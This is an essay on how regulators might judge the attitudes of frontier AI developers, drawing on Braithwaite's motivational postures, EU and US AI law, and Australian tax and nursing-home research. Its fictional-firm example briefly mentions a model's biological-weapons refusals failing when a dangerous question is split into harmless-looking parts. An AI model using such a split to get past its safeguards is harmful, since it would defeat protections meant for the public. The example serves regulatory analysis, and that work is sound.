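# Motivational postures of frontier AI developers toward their regulators

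## Regulators, AI developers and the enforcement pyramid

Motivational postures are the stances that people and firms take toward an authority that regulates them. Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian social scientist, identified five: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. The idea is associated with responsive regulation, a theory of enforcement in which officials adjust what they do to how the regulated party behaves. Both ideas may now be useful in artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaking safety rules. Its officials must judge how far to trust each company. No published study appears to have measured the postures of AI companies, so any claim about a particular company's posture has to be inferred from its public conduct.

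### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. At the time, some people held that firms obey the law only when the penalties for breaking it are severe enough, while others held that most firms will do the right thing once somebody explains it to them. Ayres and John Braithwaite thought that both sorts of firm exist, and that one firm can behave in either way at different times. They therefore argued that officials should start with persuasion, hold severe penalties in reserve and move between them according to what the firm does. They drew these responses as an enforcement pyramid, with dialogue at the wide base, penalties higher up and loss of the right to operate at the top.

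Suppose that Tarn, a fictional AI developer, is legally bound by its promise to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company releases an update without the test, and a former employee tells the regulator. An official calls Tarn's head of safety, asks what happened and explains why the test matters. If the engineers simply forgot, they run the test that week, send over the results and add a step to the release checklist, and the official closes the file.

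Now suppose that Tarn's lawyers reply that an update is not a new model, and that Tarn releases another untested update in May. The regulator sends a written warning about both releases, setting a deadline for the missing tests and explaining what will happen if Tarn misses it. Tarn misses the deadline, and the regulator imposes a fine. Tarn pays, books the money as a cost of doing business and releases another untested update in September. The regulator then suspends the model, and nobody may use it until Tarn has run the tests. If Tarn runs them and lets outside experts check the results, officials lift the suspension, and the next disagreement starts with a telephone call again.

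Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) described a real pyramid of this kind at the Australian Taxation Office, with education and dialogue at the base, visits and audits above them, and prosecution and prison at the top. The theory predicts that an authority people regard as legitimate will seldom need to use the penalties at the top, because taxpayers know they are there. The prediction depends on a credible threat. If Tarn's managers believe the regulator would never dare to suspend a popular model, the telephone call in March will influence them much less.

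The alternative is regulatory formalism, a term Valerie Braithwaite takes from John Braithwaite. Regulators list the likely problems in advance, fix a response to each and write it all into a manual. She grants that this works well most of the time for processing tax returns, where an office must treat many similar cases quickly and alike. It works less well where the law is ambiguous or the breach is serious, and officials have to use judgment. Frontier AI looks much more like these harder cases, with few companies, unfamiliar products and rules that nobody has yet tested in court. But responsive regulation takes a lot of skilled staff time, as she also acknowledges.

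It also leaves officials with the difficult choice of whom to persuade and whom to punish. Tarn's missed test in March could have come from carelessness at a company that shares the regulator's aims, a clever reading of the word "model", open refusal, or managers who had hardly noticed that they had a regulator. Officials may waste months persuading a company determined to evade the rules, or fine a well-meaning company over an honest mistake and damage a relationship that was producing good information.

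In its simplest form, the pyramid avoids this problem by starting everyone at the bottom and escalating in response to conduct, so regulators don't have to guess. But escalation takes time, and in the example Tarn released three untested updates before anyone stopped it. Officials also have to interpret conduct. In Valerie Braithwaite's account, they escalate when they see an "absence of genuine effort", and tax officers weigh how critical an offender is of his own actions and whether he is prepared to make amends. These are judgments about attitude, and motivational postures are an attempt to give officials a way of making them.

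### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly released models. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral also train large general-purpose models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind the leaders.

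Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework identifies a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and sets a level of capability at which the danger becomes serious. It then describes the tests for that level and the safeguards the company will put in place before releasing a model that reaches it. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, which companies could rewrite if they found them inconvenient. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since made some of the frameworks' contents compulsory.

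### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

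Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match the most advanced models and that harm from them could spread across the European market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should be exempt. Under *Article 55* of the Act, providers of these models have to:

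- evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

Those short phrases cover a large amount of work. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the full Code. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. According to the Code's text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

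The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have a safety framework and prescribes its contents. Each company must define tiers of risk, justify them, describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also name who inside the company is responsible. The company must send the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record in the review any failure to follow it.

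Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can see what the model did without relying on the company's summary. Signatories publish only summarised versions of these reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders trying to judge a company's attitude therefore have less evidence than the AI Office.

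The deadline for a company's first report of an incident runs from when it learns of its model's involvement, and depends on the harm. The company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting.

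One clause in the chapter already requires officials to judge a company's attitude. A signatory may hand in its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers the company "to be acting in good faith". The chapter does not explain how officials should judge good faith.

The Commission extended a broader presumption of good faith during the first year. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission explained that, in the meantime, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would help them toward full compliance. That year is over, and only models that were on the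 market before August 2025 have more time, until August 2027.

The powers that replaced it are in four articles of the Act, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form online. If Tarn sold its model in Europe, officials could proceed roughly as follows.

They could begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under Article 91, the Commission can then request Tarn's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers.

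Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that Tarn comply with its duties, or that it reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that Tarn restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Tarn offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, which gives the company a way back down the enforcement pyramid.

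Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side. When setting the amount, it takes into account any commitments the company has made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

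This is a pyramid, though officials do not have to climb it in order. The dialogue is optional at every stage, and the Act does not require a fine before a request for withdrawal. The top is also weaker than it looks, because the Commission requests withdrawal and the penalty for refusal under Article 101 is a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, which might be less than a leading model earns during a long case. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them.

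The EU may also lack the staff for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. A team of 38 can talk with a few dozen companies, but it is much less certain that it can also evaluate several frontier models at once when their developers have far larger technical staffs.

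The AI Office has at least started requesting information from companies. Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative, and takes the requests to mean that officials now expect companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it evidence that does not come from the companies.

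### The American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent, and the main duties come from two states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the most of companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

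New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law and set its start date as 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold, and trivial for the largest. SB 53 also gives California no power to take a model off the market. An official there can talk to a company like Tarn and then go to court for a modest penalty, but has no stronger sanction to use after that.

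Congress could override both laws, and members of both houses have drafted bills that would. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a House draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on the larger dangers of AI before the midterm elections. In December, after the elections, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that they would not end the patchwork of state laws, though they might bring a federal standard.

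A federal standard would not necessarily be lighter than the state laws it replaced. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Developers would no longer answer to California or New York, but a federal regulator could stop them from releasing a model.

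## The five postures and how they differ

Valerie Braithwaite identified the first four postures from what directors of Australian nursing homes told researchers about their inspectors. She used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. She added the fifth, game playing, when she later studied taxpayers. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) defines a posture as a set of beliefs and attitudes that sums up how someone feels about an authority and where they want to stand in relation to it. People form a posture by judging what the regulator stands for, what it demands and whether it takes notice of their needs and hopes.

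The three authors illustrate the differences by imagining a regulator that orders a nursing home to jump over a bar at a set height and in a set direction.

| Posture | Definition | The home's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Willing acceptance of the regulator's mission | We will jump that way as high as we possibly can. |
| Capitulation | Surrender to the authority and to the letter of its rule, without fully taking on the spirit | We will get over it, and no higher. |
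| Resistance | Strident opposition to the regulator's power and how it is used | You have no business demanding this, and residents would be better off with the bar somewhere else. |
| Disengagement | A psychological withdrawal that leaves the regulator unable to steer the person | A shrug at the latest nonsense, and a request for a drink. |
| Game playing | Bold and inventive escape from a rule, by redefining it or by changing one's own position | Our lawyers put the bar half a metre lower and say we need not jump for now. By the time we must, we may hold a different licence. |

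In the example, a committed manager clears the bar by a wide margin, while a capitulating one barely clears it. Real inspectors may need more time to see the difference. The capitulating manager stops complying once the inspector leaves and starts again at the next visit, a pattern Braithwaite and colleagues call yo-yo compliance. The committed manager keeps complying between visits because she believes in the rule's purpose.

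Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, describes capitulation as friendlier than the fear of punishment its name suggests. The nursing-home directors who capitulated valued a good relationship with their inspectors and the approval and security that came with it. They had not thought much about the goals of the rules, and they were ready to abandon the relationship if provoked. Braithwaite explains this using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's distinction between people who obey because a rule has become part of their own values and people who obey to maintain a relationship. The first group should behave well wherever they are, while the second may slip when they are no longer dealing with the authority.

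Disengagement can be undramatic. In England and Australia in the 1980s, the nursing-home researchers met matrons who had stopped going to professional meetings, some of them depressed or drinking heavily. One director of nursing said that the managers of backward homes stayed away because they were embarrassed for their peers to see how far behind they were. In a more dramatic case that Braithwaite recounts, a senior Australian barrister appeared in court in 2001 after filing no income tax return for 40 years. He explained that he had tried not to think about the tax law. Braithwaite treats this as a case of social distancing, and it fits disengagement better than game playing, since a game player would have studied the law closely.

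### Liking and deference

Social distance connects the five postures. Braithwaite takes the idea from the sociologist Emory Bogardus, who in 1928 studied how far Americans held themselves apart from immigrants they saw as a threat to their own status. A tax office or an AI regulator has much more power than a newly arrived immigrant, but people can hold themselves apart from it in a similar way. In her chapter of Drahos's *Regulatory Theory* (2017), Braithwaite divides social distance into liking, which is having a favourable view of the authority, and deference, which is accepting that it has the standing to tell you what to do. The two usually go together, but much of the theory depends on cases where a person has one without the other.

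Commitment and capitulation combine a fair amount of both, so Braithwaite groups them as accommodation. People in these postures go along with the authority, either because they want to or because refusing would be too much trouble.

Resistance is low on liking, but the resister still defers in an important sense, because she treats the authority as worth arguing with. Braithwaite describes her message as roughly that she would not fight the authority if it used its power reasonably and fairly. She wants a different rule, or the same rule applied differently, and would be content to remain under a regulator. In the nursing homes, resisters were often active in industry associations. They argued with inspectors face to face, complained to the inspectors' superiors and sometimes won.

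A long dispute over Australian tax schemes shows how this can work on a larger scale. In *The threat of taxation*, Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2005) studied people who had invested in mass-marketed schemes that the Australian Taxation Office later judged to be tax avoidance. From 1998 the Office pursued about 42,000 investors for unpaid tax from up to six years earlier, plus interest and penalties. Many said that accountants and financial planners had sold them the schemes as legal. They resented being treated as cheats and complained that nobody had consulted them. Thousands went to the ombudsman, and most refused to pay.

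In 2002 the Office acknowledged that many investors had been victims of bad advice, dropped the interest and penalties for those who were eligible, and gave them two years to pay. In the end 87% of all investors settled. Some may have stopped resisting because they felt vindicated by the Office's admission. Others may have settled because the offer halved most people's debts and refusing it was risky, since it had a deadline and the Office won two court cases while it was open.

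People who adopt the postures of disengagement and game playing withhold deference from the authority. Braithwaite calls these postures dismissive defiance and sums up their message as "You have no right to expect subservience of me." These people object to the authority having power over them at all, so better manners or a fairer procedure would not resolve their objection. Disengaged people ignore the authority, while game players take it on and expect to win. Neither group has to dislike the individual officials. According to the nursing-home book, game players bear the regulator no grudge because they see it as another player on the opposing team.

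Braithwaite analysed taxpayers' answers and found that the postures fell along two separate dimensions, one running from cooperation to resistance and the other measuring dismissiveness. A person can therefore be both highly resistant and highly dismissive, and many people are. She compares those who are more dismissive than resistant to the celebrities in the BBC series *Grumpy Old Men*, who find social conventions absurd but still go on holiday and celebrate Christmas like everybody else.

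The five postures are not ranked from good to bad. Braithwaite thinks citizens who stand too close to an authority lose the ability to criticise it. She worries particularly about capitulation, because people who do whatever they are told may not ask what an order is for, and she hopes for considerable resistance in a healthy democracy. An AI company may help its regulator by arguing publicly against a badly drafted rule, while officials may learn very little from a company that agrees with everything.

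### The three selves

Braithwaite traces the postures to different sides of a person, which *Regulatory Theory* calls the moral, grievance and status-seeking selves. Any authority is a threat because it can take away money or freedom, and each self copes with that threat in its own way.

Taxation gives the clearest examples. Someone whose moral self is dominant sees tax as a contribution to schools and hospitals, and sees herself as an honest taxpayer for whom the penalties aren't meant. Someone whose grievance self is dominant feels oppressed by the tax and doubts the integrity of the people collecting it. Someone whose status-seeking self is dominant wants wealth and position and likes winning, so she looks for ways to keep the money, often with the help of an aggressive tax adviser.

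The balance between them is supposed to produce the posture:

- A strong moral self leads to commitment or capitulation.
- Grievance that the moral self does not hold in check leads to resistance.
- A strong status-seeking self combined with a weak moral self leads to disengagement or game playing. Grievance often plays a part here too, but ambition turns it from protest into escape.

In the 2005 study, Braithwaite and colleagues combined commitment, capitulation and resistance into one scale and disengagement and game playing into another, and made their predictions about those two scales. The selves may therefore help explain why one taxpayer cooperates and another looks for a loophole, but they do much less to explain why one cooperative taxpayer is committed and another has merely capitulated, which is often what a regulator would most like to know.

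Disengagement fits the scheme least well. A successful barrister who ignores the tax office might well have a strong status-seeking self, but it is hard to see much of one in a depressed matron who avoids her colleagues. The nursing-home researchers found disengagement common among American nurse aides, and they blamed poverty, racism and the workers never having had a say. Withdrawal seems to have at least two sources, confidence that the authority cannot touch you and a loss of hope that it will ever listen.

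The moral self can also push people toward defiance. *The foundations of defiance* (2023), a study of how Vietnamese and Middle Eastern Muslim immigrants in Sydney regard the police, replaces the grievance self with a "democratic-collective" self, the sense of belonging to a community that listens to its members. It also argues that an authority can provoke defiance by threatening any of the selves. A law-abiding man may resist police officers who treat him as a suspect because they insult his picture of himself as a good citizen. The Australian investors who objected to the label of tax cheat seem to have reacted similarly. If a regulator accuses a well-meaning company of bad faith, the company's moral self, which would otherwise restrain defiance, could cause it instead.

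### Compliance, motive and ritualism

A posture is an attitude toward the regulator. It often matches whether the regulated party complies, but Braithwaite gives cases in which it does not. People who deeply resent a rule may obey it because refusing is too much trouble, or because they would have done the same thing without it. A disaster can still happen under a nursing-home director who is wholly committed to her patients' safety, particularly in a large and complicated organisation.

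Companies can also hide one posture behind another. Large American nursing-home chains taped the meetings at which inspectors presented their findings, so that head office could hear whether a local manager had argued and tell him to stop. After a few such conversations, an inspector would meet only polite managers, but those managers had not necessarily come to believe in the rules.

Braithwaite also distinguishes postures from motives. She and her colleagues had hoped to learn why nursing homes broke the rules, but they gave up looking for "true" motives after seeing how much of each inspection was spent on criticism and people's reactions to it. Directors were trying to keep their dignity in front of an official who had just marked them down. She therefore describes a posture as a kind of public statement, a way of presenting oneself that feels right and looks right to others but may leave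 out deeper reasons. A company could be committed to a regulator's mission because its founders fear a catastrophe, because its customers want safe products, or because strict rules would hurt its competitors more. The third motive might not survive a change in the market, but all three could support the same posture while they last.

The nursing-home book is most concerned with ritualism, the American sociologist Robert Merton's term for accepting the procedures for reaching a goal while losing all interest in the goal. In one run-down American home, inspectors had required the staff to write goals into each resident's care plan. The staff did so, but nobody's care improved. One resident's goal was to keep food out of her purse three days a week, and another's was to smoke in his room on only three days a week.

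Braithwaite and colleagues see capitulation as the heartland of ritualism and game playing as its cutting edge. A capitulating manager fills in the plan because somebody asked for one, while a game player fills it in to satisfy the rule at the lowest cost. Ritualism differs from both postures, though, because regulators can practise it too. The inspectors of that same home thought it should probably close, but a lawyer had recently given them a miserable time over another case and they did not want to go through it again. They completed the inspection and did little about what they had seen. An AI regulator that collected every safety framework on time but never asked whether the tests in it worked would be ritualistic in the same way.

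### Kagan and Scholz's three kinds of offender

Braithwaite developed the postures partly by testing an older classification. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three images of companies that break the law. The amoral calculator weighs the cost of complying against the risk of being caught, and needs an inspector who acts like a police officer and makes breaches too expensive. The political citizen breaks a rule because it seems unreasonable, and needs an inspector who will argue the case and adapt the rule where the company is right. The organisational incompetent does not know what the law requires, or has managers who cannot carry it out, and needs something like a consultant.

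Braithwaite and her colleagues asked Australian nursing-home inspectors questions designed to bring out these images. The inspectors sorted homes along a single line, from bad apples to good ones. They put profit-seekers and incompetents together at the bad end, apparently because they found greed and incompetence hard to tell apart in practice. They put political citizens at the good end because they considered them conscientious and likely to correct their problems without much interference.

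The result shows how inspectors thought, but greed and incompetence could still be separate causes that the inspectors failed to distinguish. The two would also need different treatment, because a fine does not teach a confused manager how to run a nursing home. Kagan and Scholz's classification therefore includes something useful that the postures leave out, which is incompetence. A company can be fully committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and still design the tests badly, and a regulator who looked only at the company's attitude would miss the problem.

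The two lists do not match exactly in other respects either. In the nursing-home book, the political citizens are the resisters. In her 2009 book, Braithwaite associates them with commitment, because committed people engage with the authority and try to influence it. She also suggests that disengagement allows someone to act as an amoral calculator. Yet the nursing-home book reports that dismissive people do not calculate much about penalties and respond more to whether the regulator seems powerful and serious. It is probably safest to treat the older list as explaining why a breach happened and the postures as describing how the offender regards the regulator.

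### McBarnet and the letter of the law

For game playing, Braithwaite relies on the sociologist Doreen McBarnet, who studied how wealthy people and companies use legal advice. McBarnet describes "creative compliance", in which a client obeys the words of a rule but defeats its purpose, carefully enough that no court can call it a crime. This takes expensive professionals, so it is mostly available to the wealthy. McBarnet also blames regulators, because if officials check only whether a transaction is technically legal, a rich client can in effect buy immunity from the law.

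American nursing homes did something similar with the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment they filled in for each resident. The codes they entered affected how much money a home received and how much trouble it had with regulators. Some homes took talented nurses away from patient care to choose the most advantageous codes. Exaggerating too obviously would have been fraud, so good coders stopped short of that.

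Australia's Chief Justice Barwick defended game playing in 1979, when he held that citizens have every right to arrange a transaction in a form that satisfies the statute, and that this freedom is basic to a free society. If the law was badly drafted, he thought, the fault was parliament's. The tax lawyer Yuri Grbich had argued the opposite in 1976, accusing his own profession of reading anti-avoidance law so technically that it frustrated decisions voters had made through their representatives. Braithwaite sides with Grbich. She thinks game playing does its greatest harm to democracy, because the players excuse themselves from responsibility for the wider social consequences, including a heavier tax burden on people less able to avoid it. But Barwick's argument is a reason to apply her "game playing" label cautiously, since a company is entitled to a lawyer and a narrow reading of an unclear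 rule is sometimes correct.

The differences between honest disagreement, resistance and game playing can be small, as with Tarn, the fictional developer whose lawyers said that an update was not a new model. If the lawyers believed this and asked the regulator for a ruling, Tarn had an honest disagreement about a word. If Tarn told the regulator that the testing rule was foolish and campaigned to change it, it was resisting. If it started calling its new models updates to avoid testing them, it was game playing. A resister wants a different rule, whereas a game player may be happy with the existing one as long as the loophole stays open. Braithwaite thinks that grey areas in tax law allow game playing to flourish, and the new rules on AI have many grey areas too.

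### Three firms and one report

Suppose three fictional developers, Alder, Brack and Corvane, each send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. All three reports are complete, arrive on time and contain the same results, which show that each developer's model refuses to help with biological weapons.

In the commitment posture, Alder's engineers would have run these tests without being asked. A month after the release, one of them discovers that the model's refusals fail when someone splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Alder calls the AI Office to report it that afternoon, while its lawyers are still discussing whether it has to.

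Brack has a conscientious compliance officer who works through the Code of Practice line by line and sends whatever it asks for. An engineer at Brack finds the same weakness. The compliance officer looks for a rule that clearly covers it, does not find one and puts the engineer's note in a folder. When an official asks in the spring whether anything has changed, she sends the note within the hour. Brack has capitulated. It will do anything the regulator asks, but the weakness went unreported until spring because the regulator did not know to ask about it.

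Corvane's report is an example of game playing. The company's lawyers noticed that the report describes the model as it will be on the day of release, so the company tested it with a strict filter. Every sentence in the report was true when Corvane sent it, but the company had already decided to loosen the filter for large customers ten days after release and to call this a configuration change.

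An official who reads the three reports on the day they arrive cannot tell the companies apart. Even the later events can be read in other ways. Alder may have telephoned because a journalist had found the weakness first. Brack's compliance officer may just have had too much to do. Corvane is the hardest case because its posture depends on when it decided to loosen the filter. If customers complained after the release that the model was refusing harmless questions, and an engineer relaxed the filter without thinking about the report, Corvane was careless, and a telephone call might be enough to fix the problem. An internal memo that set out the plan before the report was submitted would show that Corvane was playing games.

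## What the evidence shows, and whether a company can have a posture

The nursing-home research that produced the first four postures was also an unusually thorough attempt to measure compliance. The researchers interviewed the director of nursing at each of 410 homes, in large cities in four states, that the Australian government had inspected between 1988 and 1990 (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994, *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*). They could therefore compare what a director thought with what officials had recorded about her nursing home.

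Braithwaite and colleagues report that 96% of the chief executives they approached gave an interview. When two raters scored the same home, their scores correlated at .93 to .96, where 1 is a perfect match. The homes' ratings of their own compliance correlated at .88 with the state's ratings, which means the two sets of ratings shared about 77% of their variation (.88 squared).

On this evidence, a regulator can learn a lot by asking a business how well it complies. But Braithwaite and colleagues partly credit the design of Australian regulation for this, and a director who had already heard the inspectors' verdict may have repeated it to the interviewer. No AI regulator yet has ratings of this quality to compare with a developer's account of itself.

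The .88 figure is also a comparison of two ratings of conduct, so it does not show that a director's attitude toward her inspectors predicts how well she runs the home.

The same 410 interviews did cast doubt on one rival explanation, that managers comply when the likely penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found partial support for the idea that managers comply better when they expect inspectors to detect a breach, but none for the idea that the certainty or severity of punishment matters. Penalties did not matter more to directors who owned their nursing homes, although their own money was at stake. The directors' attitudes might explain their compliance better than fear of punishment does.

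### The Australian tax survey

A survey of taxpayers provided a much larger test of whether attitudes predict conduct. In 2000 researchers sent 7,754 Australians a questionnaire that included 29 statements about paying tax and about the Australian Taxation Office, and 2,040 replied. In *Dancing with Tax Authorities* (2003), Valerie Braithwaite reported a factor analysis that sorted the statements into five groups, one for each posture.

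By her count, 92% of the respondents held the posture of commitment, 73% held capitulation and 55% held resistance. At most 13% held the more common of the two dismissive postures, disengagement and game playing, and 7% held the other.

These figures add up to 240%, so most people held more than one posture. Since 92% were committed and 55% were resistant, at least 47% must have been both. It was ordinary for Australian taxpayers to believe in paying tax and also think the Tax Office was heavy-handed. It would therefore be a mistake to assign each person only one of the five postures.

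The survey probably undercounted disengaged people. Only about a quarter of recipients returned the questionnaire, and people who ignore letters from the Tax Office are unlikely to answer questions about it.

Braithwaite then compared the postures with what people said they had done. Evasion means breaking the law to pay less tax, while avoidance means arranging one's affairs to pay less without clearly breaking it. The correlations were:

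- commitment with evasion, −.05
- commitment with avoidance, −.11
- disengagement with evasion, .14
- game playing with avoidance, .17.

All four correlations go in the direction the theory predicts. Committed people evaded and avoided slightly less, and game players, who enjoy finding loopholes, tended toward avoidance. With 2,040 replies, chance is a very unlikely explanation for a correlation of .17, but only just an implausible one for a correlation of .05.

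The correlations are also tiny. Game playing accounted for about 3% of the variation in avoidance (.17 squared), and commitment accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in evasion.

An invented example shows how useful a correlation of .17 would be to an official. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 taxpayers are game players, and that 100 of the 1,000 avoid tax. With that correlation, about 30 of the avoiders would be game players. An auditor who investigated all the game players would therefore find about 30 avoiders, compared with about 13 if she picked 130 people at random. But she would also investigate 100 people who had not avoided tax, and she would miss the other 70 avoiders.

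A label that more than doubles the yield of audits is useful to a tax office with millions of taxpayers. It is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether to trust one particular company, because treating a game player as a cheat would be wrong three times in four.

The real link between attitudes and conduct could be stronger than these figures suggest, because people may not admit to evasion in a questionnaire and random errors in measuring either one push a correlation toward zero. The link could also be weaker, because the same person reported both, and someone who has avoided tax may afterwards adopt opinions that excuse it. A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether the attitude or the conduct came first.

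Nobody could repeat this exercise on frontier developers. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 270 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the .17 found among taxpayers. Only 21 companies have signed the full EU Code of Practice, and even if all of them answered honestly, researchers would almost certainly miss a correlation that weak.

### Taxpayers in dispute

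Attitudes also look different in people who are fighting the authority. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2007), in *Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation*, compared 3,253 randomly selected Australian taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax authority. They measured three ways of coping with the threat an authority poses: "thinking morally", "feeling oppressed" and "taking control". These closely resemble the moral, grievance and status-seeking selves.

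All three contributed to people's postures in both groups, and all three were significantly stronger in the group in dispute. People fighting the Tax Office unsurprisingly felt more oppressed by it, but they also thought about tax in more moral terms than other people did. An official who hears a company in a dispute talk about its principles should therefore be slow to dismiss this as public relations or to treat it as a sign that the company is about to cooperate.

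The comparison doesn't show whether the dispute changed these people. It may have, but people who already had strong feelings about tax may also have been more likely to get into a dispute and keep it going.

A study of small business owners in New Zealand gives more direct evidence that postures vary. In *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Tan and Braithwaite (2018) found that owners could hold more than one posture toward taxpaying, and that they cooperated or defied depending on the circumstances. Owners who considered the authority fair and trustworthy generally felt closer to it. Tan and Braithwaite thought that fair treatment and better knowledge of tax could reduce resistance, but that game playing and disengagement would be harder to change.

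If a small-business owner can go from cooperating with a regulator to defying it within a few months, a company with thousands of employees can presumably do both at the same time.

### One manager answering for a company

In her surveys, Valerie Braithwaite asked people questions about themselves that nobody can put to a company. In *What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC*, Parker and Nielsen (2007) pointed out that the theory came mainly from studies of individuals. They expected companies to show something similar, but thought it would be harder to measure.

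Christine Parker, a legal scholar, and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen, a political scientist, made the most serious attempt to measure companies' postures. They wrote to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) analysed three attitudes, adapted partly from Braithwaite: game playing, resistance, and a sense of duty to obey the law even where the company disagrees with it, together with shame at breaking it.

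One person filled in the questionnaire for each company. This was the chief executive, the company secretary or the chief financial officer in 42% of cases, and the general counsel or a compliance manager in another 20%. The questionnaire asked respondents to mark the opinion that most managers in their company held. Parker and Nielsen call it "problematic" to let one person report for a whole firm, though they thought they had reached the best-informed people.

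A well-informed person can still misjudge her colleagues. A compliance manager may believe that everybody respects the law because they are polite about it in front of her. A general counsel at the same company who has spent two years in litigation with the ACCC may believe the opposite.

Parker and Nielsen asked what steps managers took in practice to make sure the company complied, which they called compliance management. The strongest predictor was how well resourced the company was. Companies with closer planning and oversight by management also took more of these steps, as did companies that had dealt with the ACCC in the past six years. Companies that found the ACCC unthreatening took fewer. Together with company size, these factors explained 36% of the variation in compliance management, but only 5% of the variation in resistance and 2% in game playing. Either these attitudes depend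 on things that Parker and Nielsen did not measure, or one manager's impression of her colleagues is a very rough measure of them.

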